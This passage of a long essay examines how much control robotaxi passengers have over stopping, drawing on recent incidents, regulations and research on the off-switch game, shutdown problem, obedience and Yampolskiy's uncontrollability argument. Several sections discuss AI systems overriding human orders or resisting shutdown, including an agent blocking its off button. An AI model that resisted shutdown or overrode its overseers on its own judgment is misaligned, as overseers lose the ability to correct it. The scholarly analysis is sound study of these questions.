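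One passenger, a man named Lu, was on the city's Third Ring Road, with large lorries speeding past on both sides. His calls to the number on the car's screen kept cutting off. He eventually got through on a separate hotline, where staff promised to send a specialist. He waited nearly an hour, then rang the police. Traffic officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at around 11 pm and escorted him off the elevated road, as City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports. By Lu's account, he had been in the car almost two hours. China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles and required local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

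Lu's car fully met the literal standard, because it stopped, stayed stopped, and its doors opened. But Lu had no way to make it move again or to reach anyone who could.

A third problem arises when the car looks for a safe place to stop on a road that has none. In April 2026 a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas missed its exit, continued along a highway and tried to pull over while traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph, according to the person who posted the videos. The screen showed a message that the car was finding a safe location. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) reports that a support agent came on the line and the connection dropped seconds later.

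Sometimes the danger comes from someone outside the car who wants it to stop. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* describes people threatening Waymo passengers during their rides. Waymo's spokesperson said riders' options include calling 911 through the app, talking to support, changing the destination and pulling over. Changing the destination is probably the most useful of these for the woman who sees her attacker at the kerb, because it is the only one that directs the car somewhere else. But she would have to think of a place and enter it while frightened.

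### What the law requires

Few laws deal directly with a passenger's request to stop. The clearest duty is in European Union Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, which requires vehicles that carry people to give them a way to request a stop. The stop is a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the regulation does not entitle the passenger to an immediate stop.

Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has given the central role to a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the driving system at any time and approve manoeuvres the system proposes. When the supervisor deactivates the system, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The supervisor must then contact the passengers without delay.

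The German Act also requires the vehicle to reject any manoeuvre specified by the supervisor that would endanger people, and to go to a minimal risk condition instead. So even the supervisor does not have explicit control under German law. The definition of the minimal risk condition covers the safety of passengers, other road users and third parties, which partly fills the gap in Yampolskiy's types.

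In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. By this definition, a passenger who presses "Pull over" does not control the car in the engineers' sense, though they may well control it in the everyday sense. The Act provides for licensed operators for journeys with no person in charge on board, and leaves much of the detail to regulations. The government has planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilot passenger services by permit before then.

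California requires driverless vehicles to have a connection that lets passengers and remote staff talk if the vehicle fails in a way that endangers anyone. The state gives emergency officials more control over the cars. Since 1 July 2026, a state law called Assembly Bill 1777 has let them close off an area by sending a company an electronic message. The company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

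According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the new UN regulation requires the manufacturer to make a safety case demonstrating that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation is not yet in force. Countries in the underlying agreement have until the end of January 2027 to object, and under the UN notice the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The United States and China do not belong to that agreement, but they could adopt a parallel text by writing it into their own law.

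The draft's list of events that manufacturers would have to report also had a gap relevant to the incidents above. SAE's April 2026 comment, *ADS* (2026), points out that the draft did not require a report when a vehicle reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, or when a conflict with other traffic occurred on the way there. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. A stop between two lanes of lorries could therefore have counted as successful and gone unreported. To judge whether stopping is safe, regulators need reports of the stops that count as successful too.

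### What passengers want from a stop button

Little published evidence addresses whether a stop button makes passengers feel in control, or whether they use one well. In support of a recommendation, AVSC argued that such features can help establish confidence, but this claim does not come from an experiment.

Researchers at Loughborough University have used virtual reality to test emergencies in self-driving taxis. The university's *Expert Comment* reports that passengers often make a series of decisions as they recognise a danger, judge how bad it is, communicate with the system and recover afterwards. A stop button helps with one of these steps. In Wuhan, the system failed Lu at the communication step.

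Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues (2019), in *Breaching the Future*, studied what people expect of autonomous systems in the home. They showed 32 workshop participants deliberately rosy and bleak stories about a man called Donald and his smart house. In one bleak story, the house sends Donald's old car away for recycling and replaces it with an electric one to reduce his carbon footprint. This use of delegated control is worse than the trip to the gym, because Donald loses his car.

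The participants' reactions showed that they expected such systems to be understandable, respect social norms, coordinate with the people in the home and leave those people in control. Nilsson and colleagues studied homes, so their results provide little evidence of how a motorway passenger would want a car to respond. An off switch is sensible on a thermostat because turning off the heating only makes the house cold, but a switch that simply cut out the driving system at 70 mph would leave the car without a driver.

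This is why the operators' stop buttons leave the driving system on. The passenger is asking the system to drive the car to a stop, and they depend on it as much as before for the few seconds or minutes that takes.

### Which type of control today's cars come nearest to

Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all come closest to implicit control. Each treats "stop" as an instruction to stop the car but lets the driving system, sometimes with help from staff, decide when and where that is safe, and none promises a maximum wait.

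The Cybercab's door lever comes closest to explicit control. But Tesla qualifies it with "as soon as safely possible", and on a fast road the lever may do no more than the button. Apollo Go is hard to classify because, when Smith tried it in Wuhan, its cars did not accept a stop command, so we can't tell how literally they would follow one.

These stop functions do not provide aligned control. No operator's guide describes a car that works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives on to one. Instead, the passenger decides where to go and enters the toilet as a new destination. A support agent may also ask what is wrong and act on the answer. In that case, a person makes the judgement that Yampolskiy expected the machine to make.

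The cars do act without orders from the passenger, but this is rarely delegated control. A Cybercab may pull over if it detects that somebody is wearing a seat belt wrongly, which is at least partly for that person's own good. Schwartz's Waymo stopped because staff had closed off an area. In both cases the company had decided in advance what its cars would do, regardless of what the passenger wanted.

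## When obeying the words is worse than inferring what was meant

Most robotaxi companies have decided that a passenger who asks to stop should get a stop in a safe place, a little later. Yampolskiy thinks that compromises of this kind take some control away from the passenger without guaranteeing safety, and that every other design has a similar defect. The stop command leads into his general argument about AI, which has three premises and a conclusion:

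1. People sometimes give mistaken, contradictory or malicious orders.
2. A machine that follows such orders is unsafe.
3. A machine that overrides them is not under human control.
4. So no machine gives people both control and safety.

He concludes in his 2022 article that no type of control offers both "with 100% certainty", and that designers can at best trade one for the other. He puts it more bluntly in Daily Philosophy, writing that humanity can be "protected or respected, but not both". The difference matters because a car could fall short of certainty on both counts and still be safer and better at following instructions than most taxi drivers.

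### Testing the premises

Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control fails uses a peculiar order, "Disobey!", rather than an ordinary bad one. Whether the AI obeys or disobeys, it violates the order and is therefore uncontrolled. He models the proof on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false").

The puzzle is logically sound, but it has little to do with safety, since nobody gets hurt, or with control. No action would count as carrying out the order, so the fault lies in the order, and the car can report this and carry out the next one. A passenger couldn't even give the paradoxical order on a screen that offers only "Pull over" and "Cancel". A more realistic problem is one passenger shouting "stop" while another shouts "keep going". The car must disobey one of them, but so must a human taxi driver, and nobody concludes from this that the driver is out of control.

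The second premise is true of some orders at some moments. Braking in the lane can kill people when a lorry is close behind but harms nobody on an empty road. An ordinary car brakes whenever the driver presses the pedal, even when braking is foolish, and drivers still think of the pedal as a safety device. Yampolskiy expects people to hold machines to a higher standard than people and to reject their mistakes even when they make fewer. He may be right about the public, but the new UN rules require a system only to match a competent human driver.

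In his view, malicious orders force a choice between a dangerous AI that malicious people can control and a safe one that nobody is free to use as they see fit. However, a designer can make the AI refuse particular orders instead of particular people. If a car will not drive into a crowd, an ordinary passenger can still direct it in every other way.

Most of the argument rests on the third premise, which is also the weakest. It treats control as all or nothing, whereas Nyholm holds that control comes in degrees. A passenger whose car stops on the shoulder 13 seconds later than it could have stopped in the lane has lost some control over when and where it stops, but she still got it to stop. If she has no control, then neither does a passenger whose chauffeur waits for a lay-by before stopping. Nyholm reports a weaker form of the conclusion, that full control and complete safety may be incompatible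 "at least in some circumstances", which is plainly true of the motorway.

Yampolskiy also treats control as a matter of degree. As an AI becomes more capable, its autonomy rises and human control falls, but he thinks designers could find an equilibrium by giving up some capability in return for some control. He says such a system could be very beneficial with only limited risk, and a good driverless taxi fits that description.

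### Refusing an order for the sake of the person who gave it

Another objection to the third premise is that a machine can serve someone by disobeying them. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses the guide dog as the model. Trainers teach the dog to refuse a command to go forward when a car is coming. The handler still decides where to go and when to set out, and wants the dog because it will sometimes refuse.

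Mirsky describes the decision in five steps, which also apply to a car on the motorway. The car has a standing goal of keeping the passenger safe. It identifies the immediate goal, which is to stop, and then the probable plan, perhaps to get out at once. It checks whether that plan fits both goals, and finds that climbing out into a live lane does not. In the last step, mediation, the car can offer to stop on the shoulder, ask what is wrong or, if necessary, override the order. It can also refuse early enough to cause the passenger very little inconvenience. In one of Mirsky's examples, a guide robot could safely take the next turn but recognises that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, so it immediately proposes another route. Similarly, a car approaching a long tunnel could offer to stop before entering it.

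The dog's refusal is acceptable because the handler would withdraw the order if they knew about the traffic, just as a passenger would withdraw an order to stop if she knew the car was on a level crossing. This test doesn't settle what the car should do when a passenger knows the danger and insists anyway, which raises the question of her right to decide.

Mirsky also covers machines with more autonomy than a guide dog, and the third premise looks stronger for them. A warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives out of a burning building, and a car might exceed its programmed speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. Both machines override limits that other people set, often to protect third parties, and those people might not agree if they knew the facts.

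Yampolskiy argues against machines that know better than people do. He says an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values wouldn't be very useful. It would therefore have to impose its values on people or replace them with people who share its values. A guide dog is a counterexample, because it is useful for noticing a car that its handler hasn't, and it doesn't need different values from its handler to do that.

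### What the argument needs for superintelligence

No car can carry out every order to the letter and never endanger anyone, so its makers must decide how much obedience and how much safety to give up. But Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He chooses this hardest case because he thinks a solution to it would also cover easier ones, and he grants that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses.

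*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out, premise by premise, a case made in a podcast interview. It argues that controlling a superintelligence permanently would be like building a perpetual motion machine. People would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a century or more, while the system rewrote itself and perhaps stored parts of its code elsewhere. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise could recall 950 cars and change how they behaved. Nobody could issue a recall after human extinction, so a failure rate that is tolerable in a taxi would be too high for a superintelligence.

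The lack of a second chance is a serious reason to demand more of such a system, but it has nothing to do with the stop command. The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong, because physics rules out perpetual motion, whereas the premise about software rests on nobody having managed it so far. People also tend to confuse the lack of proof that AI can be controlled with proof that it cannot be. The publisher's announcement of Yampolskiy's book, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, reports that a proof is missing, while an opinion piece in Scientific American cites his 2022 article as showing that the control problem has no solution. The article sets out to prove the narrower claim that complete control and complete safety cannot go together.

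His third premise may also be harder to answer for a superintelligence. A passenger whose car refuses to stop in the lane can look out of the back window and see the lorry. Yampolskiy argues that nobody could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, because anyone who could would be just as smart. If people could not check the system's reasons afterwards either, they could not tell a refusal for their benefit from any other. The guide dog comparison does not solve this problem, because trainers can test the dog against traffic they can see.

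### The off-switch game

How much a machine gains by letting a person decide can partly be calculated. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action but does not know *U*, the action's value to the human. Switching off has a value of 0. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. Its designers built it to benefit the human, so the two have the same payoff.

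Acting without asking is worth the average value of *U*, written E[*U*]. A rational human who knows *U* lets the robot proceed if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative, so the result is always the larger of *U* and 0. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. In every case max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

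E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

So the robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and it gains whenever *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is nearly sure that the action is good.

Suppose a passenger calls out "Stop!" and then goes quiet, and the car must choose whether to drive on. With probability 0.6 she is fine and driving on is worth +10 to her. With probability 0.4 something is badly wrong and driving on is worth −20. Driving on without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping is worth 0. If the car asks and she answers correctly, it drives on only if she is fine, so asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

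Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever case she is in. Asking is then worth 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which falls to zero when *e* is about 0.43. If she errs more often, the car does better to stop without asking. The threshold is much lower if the car already puts the probability that she is fine at 0.95. Driving on without asking is then worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so asking is better only if she errs less than about one time in ten.

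| Car's estimate that she is fine | Best choice without asking | Asking, no errors | Asking, 10% errors | Asking, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Stop: 0 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 95% | Drive on: 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 | 6.35 |

A car that was certain it was right would gain nothing by asking its passenger, and would do worse by asking if she ever made a mistake. Not asking is harmless if the certainty is justified. But if the car is 95% confident when it should be only 60% confident, it will ignore a passenger who errs 30% of the time when it should be asking her.

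Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that the person lets the robot proceed is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less rational person. With *β* = 10, the passenger would wrongly end a good trip 27% of the time but wrongly continue a bad one only 12% of the time, and asking would be worth 3.4. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the gain from deferring is

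Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to let the robot proceed rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

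"The Off-Switch Game" includes the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a responsible car would not offer the toddler a prominent off switch. The car can be fairly sure of what it should do, and the toddler can hardly judge whether something is wrong with the driving. Designers can't solve the problem by making every machine as unsure as possible about what it should do, because a car that unsure would do little useful driving.

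Yampolskiy replies to Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, that a machine uncertain about how it should do its job is not safely controlled. But uncertainty about what a passenger wants is different from uncertainty about how to drive. The car can be certain how to reach the shoulder and still be uncertain whether she wants to go there.

The game's simplifications matter more. In the game, waiting does no harm, but a car at 120 km/h covers 100 metres while a person takes three seconds to answer. The human is also the game's only source of information about *U*. If the car could learn the same thing from a cabin camera, it might do better to block the stop, check the camera, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the machine's other sources of information as well as on well-judged uncertainty.

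Other researchers want machines that accept being stopped even if they have no doubt about their goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out assumptions under which the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent will block its off button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. Thornley proposes building an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time. A car built this way would have no reason to resist being stopped early, however sure it was of the passenger's wishes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) draws on both approaches and treats the shutdown command as a signal about what the human prefers.

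### Learning what someone wants from their orders

The off-switch game takes the machine's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that has to learn a person's preferences from their orders. In each round the person orders an action and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. Every action has measurable features, such as duration or risk, and the person gives each feature a weight that the robot cannot see. An obedient robot carries out every order. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action that scores best under those estimates.

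If the robot's model of the person is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, because it can always follow the order and departs from it only when another action looks better. The inferring robot does strictly better unless the person is perfectly rational, in which case every order is already the best action. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the robot also learns what the person wants more slowly, because their orders are poor evidence of it.

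Inferring what a person meant can be worse than obeying if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots models that lacked features the person cared about. Those robots obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always followed orders. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than if they had always obeyed.

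A feature missing from the car's model can endanger a passenger. Suppose she smells smoke, but the model omits fire and attributes every "stop" to needing a toilet. Repeating the order will only raise the car's estimate of the probability that she needs a toilet. Now suppose the model gives fire a probability of 1% and needing a toilet 99%, and that nine in ten passengers in a fire would shout "stop" three times, compared with one in a hundred who need a toilet. After the third shout, the probability of fire is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%. The car should then stop as fast as the traffic allows.

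Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is too simple. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often its own method would have followed a person's first order. A standard method, which picks the weights that make the orders most probable, should follow nearly all first orders. If it would have rejected many, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. Unlike the method that is best in theory, this one also chooses the same actions when the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is.

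A given passenger, however, may tell a robotaxi to stop only once in her life. The car can't learn what she means from repeated emergencies, so it must rely on what other passengers meant. The most urgent reasons for stopping are also the rarest, so the record of past requests contains the fewest examples of them. This lack of data favours obedience more than the theorems do. Milli and colleagues reach a similar view by a different argument. They want robots to decide intelligently when to obey in the long term, but to err on the side of obedience until their models improve. They write that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

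### When the passenger smells smoke and the car sees the lorry

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the robot can then do better by sometimes not deferring, even to a perfectly rational human who shares its goals.

Their main example is an assistant that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, which it crashes, and +5 on version 2.0. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user does best to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If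 it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, since the user now knows that any code she is asked about is modern.

The motorway example can be put in the same form. The table gives invented values for braking at once in the lane, compared with driving on to the next safe place. The passenger has information only about the row, and the car only about the column. To keep the arithmetic short, the four cases are treated as equally likely, although this greatly overstates how often fires happen.

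| | Road clear behind | Lorry close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke in the cabin | +10 | −20 |
| No smoke | −2 | −30 |

If the car always leaves the choice to the passenger, she should never ask it to brake, because braking averages −5 even when there is smoke in the cabin, so that policy is worth 0. If the car decides alone, it brakes whenever the road is clear, which is worth (10 − 2)/4 = 2. The best policy is to rule out the lane stop when a lorry is close and otherwise let her decide. The car then brakes only when there is smoke and the road is clear, which is worth 10/4 = 2.5.

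Talking can achieve the same result. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party can tell the other everything it has observed, the listener can safely make the whole decision. On the motorway, the passenger can probably say "smoke" more easily than the car can describe the traffic, which is a reason to leave the cabin microphone on.

Partial improvements in information or communication can make an assistant defer less. In a variant of the file example, the user learns her exact version number instead of just the first digit. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now asks her about one type of code instead of both. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can have the same effect. How often a machine defers is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves someone, although a passenger might reasonably also care about being asked.

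Garber and colleagues show that extra information can make the assistant ask less often even if the user draws no conclusions from being asked. The best policy on the motorway, however, requires the passenger to realise that the car offers to stop in the lane only when the road is clear. If she doesn't, she will still think a lorry might be behind them and say no, even though smoke is filling the cabin. The car would then do better to brake without asking whenever the road was clear. A short message such as "the road behind is clear" would remove the problem.

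Obeying is worth most when the machine is unsure what the person wants and the person judges well, as when an adult smells smoke in a car that has no smoke detector. In the models, obedience matters only for its results, so any right the passenger may have to stop the car when stopping is bad for her carries no weight. The case for obedience also changes as machines improve. The robots that Milli and colleagues simulated obeyed less and less as they learned, until they followed an order only when it was the best action anyway. To that extent, the mathematics supports Yampolskiy's expectation that people's control will shrink as machines become more capable.

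## How control comes in degrees: directness, robustness and five dimensions

Yampolskiy expects people's control to shrink, and he treats control as a single quantity. Nyholm distinguishes several quantities, so on his account a passenger who moves from the driving seat to the back of a robotaxi may lose some of one and gain some of another.

### Directness and robustness

*Direct control* means producing a result by acting on the thing oneself, and *indirect control* means producing it through another agent or process. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction fairly directly. Someone who asks a chauffeur to turn left controls it indirectly, provided the chauffeur is willing and able to follow instructions. Nyholm finds the same difference in the control people have over themselves. They can raise an arm just by deciding to, but to get into a good mood they have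 to do something that tends to help, such as listening to jazz or going for a run in the forest.

A stop command is always indirect because the driving system does the braking. A brake pedal is more direct, but anti-lock brakes still adjust how much of the driver's push reaches the wheels.

Control is *robust* when it persists across many circumstances. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in good and bad weather, tired or alert, while a poor driver may keep control only on a dry road when well rested.

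A system can have a good record without being robust. Suppose it snows on one day in a hundred. One driver always stops safely on dry roads but never in snow, and another fails to stop safely on one day in fifty, whatever the weather. The first driver has the better record, 99% against 98%. If both move to the mountains, where it snows on one day in four, the first driver's success rate falls to 75% and the second's stays at 98%. For the same reason, thousands of safe pullovers in normal conditions are weak evidence of what a robotaxi will do during a power cut or network failure.

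### Five dimensions, scored on five ways of travelling

Nyholm also draws five dimensions of control from the philosophical literature, and allows that there may be more:

1. whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
2. whether one understands it, and in how much detail;
3. whether one can monitor it;
4. whether one can intervene, and how precisely, often and easily;
5. whether one can change, update or stop it.

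A person who has all five dimensions of control in full, and keeps them across the widest range of circumstances, has the most control possible. Hardly anyone has that much control over anything complicated.

The table scores five ways of travelling on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (full). The scores are rough judgements about a sober adult with a driving licence on a familiar motorway. Both robotaxis let her enter a new destination, but only one lets her end the trip early. The other, which has no stop button, resembles the cars Smith rode in Wuhan.

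| | Follows her wishes | She understands it | She can monitor it | She can intervene | She can change or stop it | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving herself | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Chauffeur | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Supervised driver assistance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robotaxi with a stop button | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Robotaxi without one | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

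The chauffeur scores highest on robustness because he still gets her home when she is ill, exhausted or frightened of ice. Supervised driver assistance, where the car steers and she must watch the road, scores lowest. She keeps the pedals and the wheel, but they help only while she is paying attention, and people are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) says critics of automation have long made this point. It also says the name "Autopilot" makes Tesla's system sound more capable than it is, which is one reason supervised assistance scores low on understanding.

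The stop button changes only one score. It doesn't help the passenger understand how the car picks a stopping place, see the traffic behind, or steer or brake more finely. Adding a point for intervention as well, because pressing the button is an intervention, would count a single power twice. The button doesn't make her control more robust either. In the Wuhan outage, the cars had already stopped, so another way to stop his car would not have helped Lu.

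This suggests that some simple changes could improve control without making the car stop any sooner. A rear-view picture on the screen would raise the score for monitoring, and a message such as "no shoulder here, stopping after the tunnel" would raise the score for understanding.

It is harder to tell whether the table also ranks the five arrangements. Control is a *multidimensional* concept in the sense that Hedden and Nebel use in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, because whether and how far somebody has it depends on several underlying dimensions. One of their examples is democracy. How democratic a country is depends on its elections, turnout, civil liberties and the independence of its courts.

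In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend a rule called Strong Pareto, under which one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. The rule is about value, but it seems just as reasonable for control. It settles six of the ten comparisons in the table. Driving herself ranks above the assisted car and both robotaxis, the chauffeur ranks above both robotaxis, and the robotaxi with a button ranks above the one without.

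The other four comparisons remain open. She can intervene more finely when she drives herself than through a chauffeur, but her control is less robust. The assisted car is better than either robotaxi for intervening and stopping, but worse if she falls asleep.

The rows add up to 16, 14, 12, 9 and 8, but ranking them by these totals treats every column as equally important and every step between scores as the same size. If robustness counts four times as much as any other column, the chauffeur overtakes driving herself by 23 to 22. If it counts five times as much, the robotaxi with a button overtakes the assisted car by 17 to 16. There may be no correct weights, and so no single ranking. But any weighting that gives some importance to being able to stop puts the robotaxi with a button above the one without.

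The scores also depend on who is travelling. A blind passenger cannot drive, so the top row is no use to her, and a robotaxi may give her more control over her journeys than she has ever had without another person's help. Robustness probably also needs a separate score for each dimension, because a driver in fog, for example, can still brake as hard as ever but can no longer monitor the road.

### When several people each have some control

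The table shows one person's control, but Nyholm points out that different people may hold different parts of it. The engineers at a robotaxi company understand the driving system better than any passenger. Remote staff can monitor the car through its cameras, the operations team can change where it may drive, and the passenger can ask it to stop. Together, they might score close to 3 in every column.

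They have that much control as a group only if they can reach one another in time. Lu knew he was in danger, and Baidu had staff who could drive a car remotely, but his calls kept cutting off. Nyholm also warns that the people involved may not belong to a well-run organisation with a clear division of responsibilities. In that case, control is spread among many people, none of whom has much.

Control also depends on how designers combine people's powers. Suppose a passenger and a remote operator each independently fail to notice an emergency 10% of the time. The car fails to stop in only 1% of emergencies if either can stop it alone, but in 19% if both must agree. Requiring agreement does reduce unnecessary stops from false alarms, which is presumably part of why Zoox's staff confirm a passenger's request before the vehicle pulls over.

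With some AI systems, even the whole group may score badly. Nyholm notes that nobody fully understands the patterns in some artificial neural networks, and that people who can control a system in a laboratory may find it much harder to control outside it.

### Giving up direct control to gain more of it

People often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that it is taking control away from them. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) gives this pattern its name. *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) had already explained why the paradox is only apparent.

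Their solution is to separate control, which is a capacity, from controlling, which is an activity. An adult walking along a pavement controls her steps without thinking about them, because she has mastered walking. A mountaineer on icy rocks in the dark has to think about each step, an example they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. More control therefore "results in less controlling", because people can stop attending to something as they get better at it.

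A person can also engage in the activity without having the capacity. In another of their examples, a security guard watches the entrance to a bank all night while robbers get in from underneath. The guard is controlling the entrance but has no real control over whether anybody robs the bank.

The same distinction applies when people delegate to a machine. A university department that installs automatic corridor lights no longer switches them on and off, but it may have better control over its energy use because nobody can forget to turn the lights off. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think control here depends on whether the staff can reverse the decision, for instance at the next department meeting. If the university's administrators imposed the lights and the staff have no say, the staff do not control the lights, even if the arrangement suits them perfectly.

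They think military drones need a shut-down button but corridor lights do not. A political leader who approved the drones might be responsible for what they do, but without a way to shut them down she would no longer control them. The relevant difference is probably how much time there is to intervene. If the lights are badly set, waiting a week for the next meeting wastes a little electricity, whereas a drone can kill someone in seconds. A car on a motorway is more like a drone than a light in this respect. A passenger who smells smoke can't wait for the company to review its software, so she needs a way to stop the car during the trip.

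Delegation therefore adds control under two conditions. The first is that it makes the person more likely to get what she wants. Let *d* be the probability that she would stop the car safely by herself, *u* the probability that her driver understands the request, and *s* the probability that he then carries it out safely. If every misunderstanding counts as a failure, delegating improves her chances when

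*u* × *s* > *d*.

On an icy road she might have *d* = 0.90, while a professional chauffeur has *u* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.98. Asking him succeeds 97% of the time, so she does better to let him drive. If her *d* is 0.99 on a dry road and his chances are unchanged, she does better to drive herself. A robotaxi may have a higher *s* than the chauffeur but a lower *u*, especially when the passenger's reason for stopping is unusual.

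The second condition is that she can take the decision back. If she can't, she may get good results but has no control over them, like the staff under the imposed lights or Yampolskiy's passenger, who might enjoy the workout at the gym.

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio name two risks that make direct, conscious control preferable. One is that an automatic routine may conflict with the person's wider goals, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it. The other is that an outsider, such as a hacker in the case of a robotaxi, may take control and use it against the person's interests. They also admit that people delegate for reasons other than effectiveness, such as commercial pressure, so a company's decision to automate something is not evidence that anyone controls it better.

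People's sense of control is a poor guide to whether they have it. Chanseau, a robotics researcher at the University of Hertfordshire, found that people felt more in control of a home robot when it worked semi-autonomously than when it worked automatically. They still preferred the automatic mode for carrying biscuits. But they did not want the robot to choose the date of a doctor's appointment, because that made them feel infantilised. So people will accept feeling less in control when little is at stake, but apparently not when the decision is personal. Feeling in control may matter in politics too. Di Nucci argues that citizens delegate power to representatives to govern themselves better, and that many voters then feel powerless.

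Delegation can also leave someone with the activity of controlling after the capacity has gone. A person supervising an assisted car has her hands near the wheel and her eyes on the road, which feels like control. If the car does something dangerous too quickly for her to react, she is like the guard at the bank, performing the activity without the capacity. In its report on a fatal 2016 Tesla crash, which Shneiderman cites, the US National Transportation Safety Board warned against adding automation just because it is possible, without enough thought for the people using it.

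The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a worse case. The aircraft had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, its designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and the pilots were not trained to override it. The pilots were still at the controls, but on Nyholm's list they scored close to zero for understanding the system and for being able to stop it.

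### What scales of automation leave out

Engineers tried to put the division of work between people and computers on a scale long before philosophers listed the dimensions of control. The best-known attempt is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report about remotely operating underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its scale has ten levels, which run roughly as follows when applied to a passenger in a car that might stop somewhere.

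| Level | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so she finds a place and stops the car herself |
| 2 | Lists all the places where it could stop |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one place |
| 5 | Stops there if she approves |
| 6 | Gives her a limited time to object, then stops |
| 7 | Stops, then always tells her |
| 8 | Stops, and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Stops, and tells her only if it decides to |
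| 10 | Decides everything and ignores her |

The scale covers cases that Yampolskiy's four types miss. A car that announces a rest stop and asks whether to pull in is at Level 5, well short of delegated control. Waymo's "Pull over" function is close to Level 6 for the choice of where to stop, because the car picks a place and goes there unless the passenger cancels. The same car is close to Level 10 for steering. A level therefore describes a particular decision, not the whole car. Sheridan and two colleagues refined the scale in 2000 by separating four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

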